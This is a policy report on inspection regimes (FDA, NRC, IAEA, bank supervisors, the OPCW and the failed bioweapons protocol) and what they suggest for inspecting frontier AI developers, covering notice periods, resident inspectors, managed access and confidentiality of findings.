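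The FDA oversees more drug plants than it can inspect each year, so it ranks them by risk. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) reports that for fiscal year 2020 the agency listed about 4,200 plants and had the staff for 1,500 routine inspections. It set aside 450 of these for plants it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, then gave the other 1,050 to the plants with the highest risk scores. The five-year rule keeps low-scoring plants from going uninspected indefinitely.

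When inspections stopped during the pandemic, the rule left little room for choosing plants by risk. Overdue plants took up 30 per cent of the planned routine inspections in 2020, 49 per cent in 2021 and more than 80 per cent in 2022. The FDA has also been short of staff. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), it carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36 per cent fewer than in 2019. The vacancy rate among investigators rose from 9 to 16 per cent between November 2021 and June 2024.

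One response is to make some visits shorter. Express Pharma's *US FDA launches pilot for one-day inspectional assessments across facilities* (2026) reports that the FDA began a trial of one-day assessments in April 2026, mainly at lower-risk sites, and had finished about 46 by the end of the month. In most of them, inspectors found nothing that called for action, and they could stay longer if they saw a problem.

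An AI regulator should borrow the IAEA's method, which starts with how fast things can go wrong. A training run may last three months, so an inspector who came once a year could easily never see one in progress. Ranking companies by risk is less useful when there are only a handful, but it could help the regulator choose which training runs to inspect.

### Warning the plant

The IAEA's model agreement of 1972 requires at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It also lets the agency make some routine inspections with no notice. Visits under the Additional Protocol, called complementary access, normally need 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already on a nuclear site need to give only two hours' notice to see another building there, and less in exceptional circumstances. Staff cannot dismantle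 a row of centrifuges in two hours, and they would struggle to remove every trace of uranium dust in that time.

How much notice the FDA gives has depended on where the plant is. GAO found that domestic inspections were almost always unannounced, while foreign plants often had up to 12 weeks' warning. No law required this, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* points out. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) mentions some of the FDA's practical reasons, such as unreliable transport in remote areas and the need for escorts in restricted economic zones. Investigators also needed visas and often relied on translators supplied by the plant.

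According to *Bottle X* (Eban, 2019), Altaf Lal, the new head of the FDA's India office, learned in 2013 that companies used the notice period before inspections to forge records. Some hotels passed on investigators' itineraries, and executives at different companies shared the news in a WhatsApp group. Lal persuaded headquarters to try short notice or none for every inspection in India, and his colleague Atul Agrawal took over the travel arrangements so that companies would not know who was coming or when.

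The first visit, to a plant owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy, was due on a Monday in January 2014. Agrawal feared that the date had leaked and moved the visit to Sunday. Two investigators found dozens of workers in the laboratory backdating forms for the next day's inspection. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. At another company's plant, investigators found perfect records of sterility tests for which no samples existed.

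According to Eban, the share of inspections that ended in the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60 per cent during the trial. It is hard to know how much of that rise came from the element of surprise. GAO reports that the FDA had no adequate protocol or criteria for evaluating the trial, so changes in which plants it visited or who inspected them could also have affected the figure. The notebook is better evidence because it shows directly what staff at one plant did with advance warning.

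The FDA ended the trial in the summer of 2015. Eban describes the decision as unexplained and points to political pressure to approve more cheap medicines. According to GAO, the agency said it ended the trial because the protocol was weak and it needed to analyse the data it had collected before going further. The FDA kept some practices from the trial. It stopped involving companies in its travel arrangements and began having colleagues brief investigators before an inspection.

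Congress later told the FDA to try again and gave it $3.5 million. A second trial started in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 the FDA had made 114 trial inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). This time the agency wrote an evaluation plan first, and GAO was satisfied with it. The FDA was still studying interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*.

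In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand its use of unannounced inspections at foreign plants. It said inspectors found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign plants usually had warning. The difference may arise because foreign plants are worse on average, or because the FDA mainly sends inspectors abroad to plants it already has concerns about. In either case, inspectors still found serious deficiencies at plants that had weeks of notice.

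The FDA made 87 per cent of its inspections in India without notice in its latest fiscal year, up from 47 per cent the year before, according to News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*. The newspaper says that year ended in March, although the US government's fiscal year ends in September. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that unannounced inspections also increased in China.

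Some NRC inspectors work full time at American nuclear plants, so the staff always know that inspectors are around. The NRC's rule against announcing an inspector's arrival serves instead to stop the control room from phoning the pump house to warn that the inspector is on the way.

### Inspectors who stay

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies.

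Several arguments support this kind of continuous attention from a dedicated team. A firm can learn to pass fixed reports and scheduled visits, but it has more trouble preparing for an official who may ask about anything at any time. Large banks and reactors are also so complicated that a visitor may spend most of a short inspection learning how they are run. Serious problems may also develop between visits, since a bank can fail within days.

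Permanent inspection teams are expensive, so they make sense only where accidents would do severe damage and there are few firms to watch. Both conditions seem to hold for the most capable AI models, which only a few American companies build. AI companies do much of their safety testing when they release a model, but their own staff may already have been using it for months, for example to help build the next one. An inspector who came only for the release would miss that period.

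*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* sets a stricter test, under which supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve that goal. Wills, its author, argues that the leading AI developers meet this test. The last condition is the most doubtful, because there is no agreed way yet to measure whether an AI model is safe. Bank and nuclear supervisors have standard measures, even if those are open to dispute.

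Supervisors can be based outside the firm, as British bank supervisors mostly are. An AI supervisor could read documents and test results remotely, but work that needs a model's weights should probably happen on the developer's premises, so that the regulator does not hold a second copy that could be stolen.

The main objection to resident inspectors is capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of the firms they regulate. The prospect of higher pay at those firms is one cause, but inspectors may also come to share the views of the people they see every day. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision, which found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up.

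Wills's remedies include moving supervisors to another firm at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job at a firm they supervised, and having one team examine the same question at several firms. Each has drawbacks. Officials who move on take with them the detailed knowledge that was the reason for having a dedicated team, and with only a few AI developers, there are few places to move to.

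### What the residents missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the crack and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the cooling water, at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

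The damage had built up over several years, while the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant. Rust and boric acid were clogging the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that workers had to change them every day or two, instead of the normal once a month. In a 2004 report, GAO concluded that inspectors had known of several such warning signs but had not understood what they meant. The NRC had not treated boric acid on the lid as a serious danger, and had rated the plant a good performer in its assessments.

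Another decision looks more like capture. In late 2001 NRC staff were worried about cracked nozzles at reactors of this type and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year for an inspection. The company asked for more time, and the NRC agreed to wait until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the company money had played a large part. However, the officials who agreed to the delay were at headquarters. The residents failed because they lacked knowledge, and rotating them more often would not have fixed that. They needed specialists who knew what the acid could do to steel, and someone whose job was to put the separate signs together.

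The same could easily happen at an AI company. Inspectors who sat in the office every day might see a strange test result, a gap in a log and a worried email without realising that the three were connected.

### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

The NRC has recently moved towards less inspection, following the ADVANCE Act, a law on nuclear energy, and Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump told the agency to streamline its work. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that in 2025 the agency told inspectors to carry out the minimum number of checks each procedure allows, instead of aiming for a number between the minimum and the maximum. According to a paper by NRC staff, the agency also cut cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three and reduced its main engineering inspection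 team from seven people to six.

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for deeper cuts. Together with the 2025 changes and others then proposed for security, these reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps its two residents, who take over some of the visiting teams' work. Inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews are enough, and will record fewer problems of very low safety significance. The commissioners kept a team inspection of how well plants find and fix their own problems. It will take place every three years, with two inspectors examining one area, where four inspectors had examined four, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.

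Security drills use mock attacks to test the guards at nuclear plants. By 2028 the plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The NRC argues that plants have become safer since the present system began in 2000 and that many inspection hours turn up very little. In a CNN report from before the vote (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency*), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, makes this argument and says companies now manage security, radiation protection and emergency planning well. An unnamed NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, was more worried about political control of the agency, and recalled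 the lax self-inspection that preceded the Fukushima disaster.

Few findings are weak evidence for cutting inspections, because inspectors looking in the wrong place also find little. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had good ratings until workers happened to find the hole in its reactor vessel head. The new arrangement relies on resident inspectors and cuts visits by specialists, whose knowledge the residents at Davis-Besse lacked. But the NRC has 25 years of records from the whole reactor fleet, covering unplanned shutdowns and near-accidents as well as inspection findings. Those records are a better basis for a cut than the finding rate alone, and much better than anything an AI regulator would have in its first years.

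The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. In a letter dated 18 September 2026 and published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its changes on safety and independent oversight. They gave the chairman 15 days to explain each change.

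### When the schedule leaks

A regulator that checks only a sample of a firm's work depends on the firm not knowing what is in the sample. The PCAOB inspects a selection of each large accounting firm's audits and uses the results to judge the firm's work as a whole. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired a PCAOB official after doing badly in these inspections. The official brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. Over the next two years a PCAOB employee leaked more lists.

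Senior KPMG partners used the lists to have staff review the chosen audits and improve the files before the inspectors saw them. This was easiest when the list came early, because auditors then had 45 days after issuing their report to finish assembling the paperwork. In early 2017 a KPMG partner who had received such a warning reported it, and the firm told the regulators.

In June 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating by staff on internal training exams. A jury had convicted a former KPMG partner and the PCAOB employee of fraud that spring. Those convictions were later thrown out after an appeals court, in another case, took a narrow view of when a government agency's confidential plans count as property that can be stolen. A law that sets up an inspectorate should therefore make leaking its schedule, or using a leaked one,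 an offence in its own right.

The improved files made KPMG's sample look better than the rest of its work, so the board could no longer use the sample to judge the audits it had not seen. A regulator can limit the damage by choosing its sample late and telling few people, as Agrawal did in India by booking the investigators' flights outside the FDA's own travel system. It can also require firms to lock their records before it chooses, so that a leaked list of the sample is of little use. AI developers would then have to write the log of each training run to storage they cannot edit afterwards. Because there are so few developers, each will always expect a visit before long, and the inspectorate can keep secret only which runs and records it means to examine.

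## Inspecting a site without exposing its owner's secrets

A firm will treat its secrets as a reason to keep inspectors out unless someone works out in advance how much the inspectors need to see. The two sides can first agree on what the inspector must be able to establish, then go through the site and decide what bears on it. The owner can cover up the rest. At a uranium enrichment plant, the inspector has to establish whether the plant is making bomb material. That requires looking at the pipes and taking some radiation measurements, but not learning how the machines' bearings work.

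### The trouble with centrifuges

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is U-235, the kind of uranium atom that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent U-235, and bomb designers want about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed in a tall cylinder, so that the heavier atoms drift to the wall and the gas near the middle becomes richer in U-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade and house the cascades in a cascade hall. To make bomb material with the same machines, operators would have to join cascades end to end or send the enriched gas through again.

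A centrifuge's spinning parts are worth hiding from countries seeking nuclear weapons as well as from commercial rivals. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left a job with a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them in its bomb programme.

Staff at Urenco's centrifuge plant in Almelo, in the Netherlands, refused to let inspectors into the hall, according to a former safeguards official. His account appears in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, a US government laboratory. Inspectors could work outside the hall, but from there they could not rule out that the plant was enriching uranium further than it should. Disputes over access delayed a standard inspection method for centrifuge plants by more than ten years, according to Walker's *The Hexapartite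 Safeguards Project* (2017), which draws on British, German and American government papers.

### Two hours to the cascade hall

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980. Its members were the three Urenco countries, the United States, Japan and Australia, together with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate.

*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American paper for the project, first listed what inspectors would have to confirm at a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. The plant must hold no highly enriched uranium (20 per cent U-235 or more), its declared stocks and flows of low-enriched uranium must be correct, and the building must match its declared design. The paper then identified which steps in cheating an inspector could detect only from inside the cascade hall. These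 included the enriching itself but not carrying the finished uranium away.

They combined the possible instruments with the places to put them and the people who might handle them, which gave 290 combinations. Of these, 84 looked workable, and they reduced those to ten inspection strategies. Under the most intrusive strategy, inspectors would walk the floor every week or month with their own instruments. Under the least intrusive, radiation monitors would sit on the roof or behind openings in the wall, and inspectors would rarely go inside.

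Gordon and colleagues rejected one compromise that might appeal to an owner, in which a plant employee films the hall while the inspector waits outside. They thought the staff could too easily misrepresent where the camera was or what it was filming, even if it had a clock or there were markers to log its position.

The politics were harder than the engineering. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands could not agree on a common position, and by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo on their own. Walker still thinks the result was better than anything the Dutch would have negotiated alone.

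In March 1983 the members agreed on an arrangement called limited-frequency unannounced access. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the terms. At a medium-sized plant, inspectors would enter the cascade hall between 4 and 12 times a year, and the operator had to let them in within two hours of a request. They could make the request during an ordinary visit or arrive without warning. Another 12 to 15 visits a year would check the uranium outside the hall.

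Inside the cascade hall, inspectors look for equipment that could feed uranium in or draw it off, and for cascades that someone has joined together. They hold detectors to the pipes and wipe surfaces for dust. To spot changes, they compare the hall with an album of reference photographs, which normally stays at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authority. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes these checks and states that the IAEA does not need the internal details of rotors, bearings and housings. Owners generally keep surveillance cameras out of the hall and seldom let inspectors draw gas from the cascades.

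The agreement for a particular plant can also fix the route inspectors walk, which must run the whole length of the hall so that they can confirm its size. Durst and colleagues advise designers to leave no hidden basements beside the hall, run the pipes in plain view with coloured labels, and make the dials easy to cover. An inspector can then trace every pipe without reading the operating conditions.

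Two hours' notice gives the staff time to cover the dials. As with the Additional Protocol's short-notice visits, which also allow two hours, they have little chance of undoing a rearranged cascade undetected. But some countries do not open the hall at night, at weekends or on holidays, so a cheat who repiped a cascade on Friday evening would have much longer to undo the change.

The 1983 arrangement also did not specifically address a plant that secretly fed in undeclared uranium to make extra low-enriched uranium. The unannounced visits were meant to detect highly enriched uranium, but a second plant could enrich the extra material to bomb grade with comparatively little further work.

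Boyer and colleagues calculated how many random visits would catch this. They assumed an operator who hid a fifth of the plant's capacity and so needed about 19 days to make a significant quantity, in this case 75 kg of U-235 in low-enriched form. The operator would stop cheating during the two-week annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days to choose from. With 13 random inspections a year:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 19/351)¹³ ≈ 51 per cent

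With six inspections the chance falls to about 28 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors see the extra cylinders of uranium, but staff could wheel them away before letting the inspectors in. Boyer and colleagues therefore proposed cameras at the points where cylinders connect to the cascades. The IAEA could switch the cameras on only when it announced an inspection, so they would record very little of the plant's ordinary business.

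### The screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was about to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges its navy had designed. When IAEA inspectors visited in April, Brazil would not let them see much of the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Brazilian officials said their machines were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier equipment and that a competitor who saw them could steal the design. They offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the surrounding area, the association reported.

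Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* attributes the secrecy to the magnetic bearings. Brazil's design used two where others used one, and officials reportedly doubted that two hours was long enough to hide them. The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges to make sure nobody was diverting material, which was consistent with its requirements elsewhere.

The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that in October Brazil proposed leaving the tubes and valves in view and screening the rest. Inspectors returned in November to verify the plant's design, and on 25 November the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. According to Squassoni and Fite, the terms appeared to let Brazil cover the bearings in the first part of the plant, which had four cascades, but require it to redesign the casings for the later parts. The IAEA would add surveillance where uranium gas entered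 and left the cascades. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

The IAEA gave up very little by accepting covered bearings, since its inspectors need to follow the pipes and don't need to see the bearings. A covered bearing also matters less when cameras record the uranium going in and out. Accepting the opening position would have been a larger concession, because it kept much of the plant out of sight.

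Some observers never believed Brazil's commercial explanation for its secrecy. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuges came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and there was evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was wholly Brazilian. The evidence against Brazil was circumstantial. The IAEA had bargained only for enough access to check what Resende produced, so the settlement would not have exposed a copied design.

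### Managed access under the chemical treaty

Centrifuge inspectors return to the same hall for years and know roughly what it contains, but chemical weapons inspectors may have to enter an undeclared barracks or pharmaceutical laboratory because another government suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has general rules for protecting secrets, known as managed access. Britain had tested the idea in practice inspections of its own military sites before negotiators finished the treaty.

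Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex lets the host government remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, log off computers and turn off instruments that show data. The government can also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed weapons chemicals and their breakdown products, so that a sample does not reveal a company's other products. This limited analysis could miss a weapon that is not on the treaty's lists. The lists did not include Novichok nerve agents until 2020, although attackers had used one in 2018 to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England.

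The host can also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings, or of rooms within a building, at random. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and the inspectors may pick ten. If four rooms hold evidence of a weapons programme, the chance that they pick at least one of them is about 70 per cent. If only one room does, it is 25 per cent. Random choice therefore works fairly well for catching a large operation but poorly for finding a single locked laboratory. It fails altogether if staff can move things between rooms after the inspectors have chosen, so someone has to lock the building first.

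A host that covers an object or closes a door must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift one corner of a cover, or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The IAEA's Additional Protocol has a similar rule. According to Durst and colleagues, the plant's owner must say in advance what it wants to protect and why, and the limits must not stop inspectors from reaching a credible conclusion. If the owner conceals too much, the matter can go to the IAEA's board.

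The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon at Parchin, a military site near Tehran, and had been asking for access since 2012. Iran demolished and altered buildings there before allowing sampling in 2015. Even then, Iranian staff took the samples while the IAEA monitored them, which was a weak substitute for sampling by inspectors. The agency accepted the procedure but concluded that Iran's earlier work on the site had seriously undermined verification, so the three-year delay probably mattered more than who took the samples.

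At the start of a routine inspection of a chemical plant, managers have up to three hours to brief the team, including on access restrictions and confidentiality rules, according to NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

Managed access was meant mainly for challenge inspections, in which one member state demands that the OPCW inspect any place in another member state. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

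The OPCW gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The two sides may then argue over the site's boundary, and the host can hold the team outside for up to 108 hours after landing. A government could therefore have five days between the first notice and inspectors entering the site. While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. Once inside, they have 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

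As far as the public record shows, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The United States has publicly accused Syria, Russia and Iran of violations without requesting one, and the OPCW sent fact-finding missions to investigate chemical attacks in Syria instead. Andersson Sundén and colleagues (2026) write that states do not request these inspections when a great power backs the accused.

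Even when the accused government has no powerful friend, requesting a challenge inspection is risky. The accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, and the accused has five days to clean up. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused government can cite their report for years. The United States had its own reasons for caution, since the 1998 act that implements the treaty lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, an exception the treaty does not contain.

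Nobody can test whether the threat of inspection alone deters cheating, as defenders of the system can argue. The threat must have lost some of its force, since no government has carried it out in almost thirty years. For a future AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings from compute monitoring trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

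### Boxes that answer yes or no

Some objects, such as nuclear warheads, are too secret for an inspector to look at even through a gap in a cover. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how inspectors might confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a dismantled weapon. An ordinary radiation detector can confirm this, but its full reading also reveals details of the weapon's design.

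An information barrier is a shielded box with a detector and a computer inside. The computer compares the measurement with limits that both sides have agreed on, and the box shows only a green or a red light. American scientists demonstrated one to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real, still-classified weapon part. Among other things, the box checked whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than a set amount. Centrifuge plants use a cruder device of this kind, a "go/no go" monitor on the product pipes that signals the presence of highly enriched uranium.

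Each side has good reason to distrust a box the other built. The host worries that the box stores the full reading for the inspector to recover later, while the inspector suspects a hidden switch that turns the light green. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists worked on a design simple enough for both sides to check every part, but even a simple chip is hard to examine completely without destroying it.

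Random choice can help an inspector trust equipment that the host built. Suppose the host makes ten identical boxes for measuring a warhead, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the one that measured the warhead, since it might hold secrets. If dismantling always exposes a rigged box, the host's best plan is to rig five of the ten, which gives a 28 per cent chance that a rigged box is used without being detected. If the inspector dismantles three boxes, the host's best chance drops to about 13 per cent. In practice, the inspector might also miss a well-hidden fault when dismantling a box. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with devices for monitoring AI chips, since rival states would have to vet those devices together.

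In 2014 the scientists Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a measurement that never records the secret. Neutrons passing through a warhead leave tiny bubbles in a row of detectors behind it. A genuine warhead would leave R bubbles in a given detector, where R is secret and varies along the row. Before the test, the host privately loads that detector with N − R bubbles, where N is a number both sides know. A genuine warhead adds R, so every detector reads about N, and the inspector learns only that the warhead is genuine. A fake adds a different number, so the readings differ from N. To stop the host from loading a row to suit a fake, the inspector decides at random which row goes behind the warhead under test and which behind a reference warhead.

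The method still needs a reference warhead that the inspector is sure is real, perhaps one chosen at random from a missile on duty. Testing for agreed properties needs no reference warhead, but a lump of plutonium that was never in a weapon could pass the test.

### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants and accept short visits to sites picked at random, and it provided for investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft and that redrafting would not change this.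 He argued that the protocol would do little to catch or deter cheats and would endanger defence secrets and confidential business information.

The American drug industry had lobbied hard on the last point. Its trade association, PhRMA, accepted investigations where there was specific evidence but opposed routine visits. A company's most valuable asset may be the microbe that makes its product, and a few cells on a swab are enough to grow the whole strain, much as one copied file contains a whole AI model. Foreign inspectors might also learn a great deal from the layout of a plant and the settings on its tanks, and news of a visit might make the public think the company was under suspicion.

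Supporters of the protocol replied with evidence from practice visits. States including Britain, Canada, Australia and Brazil had run them at vaccine plants and laboratories, and reported that managers could protect commercial secrets under managed access without making the visit pointless. Drug companies also let in FDA inspectors, who see far more than the protocol's visitors would have. The companies countered that an FDA official who leaks a trade secret commits a crime under American law, while a foreign inspector who has flown home may be beyond the reach of prosecutors.

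The practice visits are good evidence on whether inspections can protect secrets, though the hosts were volunteers and had time to prepare. They are poor evidence on whether inspectors would have caught a violation, because none of the hosts was hiding a weapons programme. The draft let the host decide how much a visitor saw, which protected companies but also made violations easy to hide. Any change that met one of the two American objections Mahley raised would therefore have made the other worse.

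Inspecting a biological plant puts its owner's secrets at greater risk than inspecting a centrifuge plant. Highly enriched uranium gives off radiation that a detector can pick out through the wall of a pipe, but no instrument can tell whether a tank of bacteria is for a vaccine or a weapon. The same organism may serve for both, and staff can sterilise the tank in hours. Inspectors therefore have to judge from records, staffing and the scale of the work, which companies want to keep to themselves. In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to set up a working group to discuss verification again.

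### Techniques and how owners abuse them

| Technique | What it protects | What it still proves | How an owner can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry after a short fixed delay | Anything staff can cover or switch off in time | Nobody has made a large change to the equipment | Stretch the delay over nights and weekends, or wheel the evidence away |
| Fixed route | Whatever lies off the route | The equipment along the route matches the declaration | Put the violation somewhere else |
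| Covers over equipment and dials | Designs and operating settings | Which machines are there and how pipes connect them | Cover the evidence too, and call all of it a trade secret |
| Removing papers and logging off computers | Business and military information | The physical state of the site | Remove incriminating records with the rest |
| Random choice of rooms | The contents of rooms nobody picks | A large violation is unlikely | Keep the violation in one room, or move it after the choice |
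| Samples tested only for listed substances | Other products and processes | Those substances are absent from the sample | Use a substance that is not on the list |
| Another way of showing compliance | The object or place the owner withholds | Only as much as the substitute can show | Offer a weak substitute, or clean up first |
| Measurements by the owner's staff | Everything the inspector would have seen inside | Very little, unless the inspector can confirm what they measured and where | Measure the wrong object |
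| Information barrier | The full measurement | The object passes the agreed test | Rig the box, or present a different object that passes |

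## Protecting and publishing what inspectors learn

Managed access limits what inspectors see, but they still learn things a site's owner would rather keep private. Regulators nearly always protect a company's trade secrets, but they disagree about whether to publish inspectors' findings, which can embarrass a company or frighten a bank's depositors.

### Duties of silence

The Trade Secrets Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal, without legal authority, what they have learned at work about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or finances. Convicted employees face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their jobs. The act covers a few outsiders, such as private-sector staff on a formal exchange with an agency, but it does not list contractors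 in general. An AI agency would probably hire contractors for some of its technical work, so its own statute should name them.

Prosecutions under the act are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, which draws on federal enforcement records, listed two for fiscal year 2026 as of August. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the act. A company can ask a court to stop a planned release, but this helps only if it learns of the release in time. Since 1987, an executive order has directed agencies to notify companies before releasing material of this kind.

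FDA inspectors are also bound by section 301(j) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to "any person", not just officials. It is narrower than the Trade Secrets Act because it covers only trade secret methods and processes. But it also forbids using a secret for one's own advantage, so it would apply to an inspector who used a manufacturing method in a private business without telling anyone. The FDA may share the secrets within its parent department, and with a court when they are relevant to a case under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

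The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone else. Until 2019, many courts also required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in a case about food stamp sales, and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private.

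Exemption 4 would protect a developer's training code in an AI agency's files, but it would probably not protect the results of the agency's own tests, because the agency did not obtain those from anyone. Congress would have to decide whether the public may see those results.

Exemption 8 covers anything "contained in or related to" reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions. According to the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, courts read this broadly and have applied it to entire reports, to emails about an examination, and to brokers and debt collectors as well as banks. Under an exception dating from 1991, when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, the agency's inspector general must report on it, and the agency may not use Exemption 8 to black out information about the bank.

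The IAEA has similar duties. Under its 1972 model agreement, the agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and may pass what it learns about a state only to its governing board and to staff who need it for their work. It may publish summaries if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. The Additional Protocol adds stricter rules, including ones on staff contracts and on what happens after a breach. The IAEA can dismiss an employee who leaks, but only a government can prosecute. These duties don't stop diplomats from leaking, and the agency's confidential reports on Iran have regularly reached journalists soon after member states received them. The EU's AI Act also has confidentiality rules.

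### What the public gets to see

The NRC posts most of its inspection reports online, with the name of the plant, the problem and how serious the inspectors thought it was. A company that wants something withheld as proprietary must explain why in a sworn statement. The main exception is physical security. The public learns whether inspectors found security problems at a plant, but not the details, which could help an attacker.

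At the end of a drug plant inspection, FDA investigators who have seen possible violations give the company a written list of them, called a Form 483. The agency publishes some of these lists and releases others on request, after blacking out trade secrets and confidential business information. It also routinely posts warning letters on its website. The blacked-out parts often include the names of the drugs, because the agency treats the link between a factory and a product as a commercial secret. Patients can therefore read that a factory had mould in its sterile area without learning whether it made their medicine, which may be what they most need to know.

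Bank examiners' reports, ratings and letters are confidential supervisory information. According to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), a national bank needs the OCC's approval to disclose them, apart from some listed exceptions, so it generally can't advertise an excellent rating or warn its shareholders about a terrible one. Regulators have had to publish formal enforcement orders since 1989, but most supervision never leads to one.

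### Why bank findings stay secret

Courts have given two reasons for the secrecy, according to the Department of Justice guide. The main one is that a frank report on a weak bank could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. The other is that banks would be less open with examiners if competitors and the public could read the results. *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act*, a recommendation from ACUS, a federal body that advises on how agencies work, also records a concern that examiners might write more cautiously if they expected their reports to be published.

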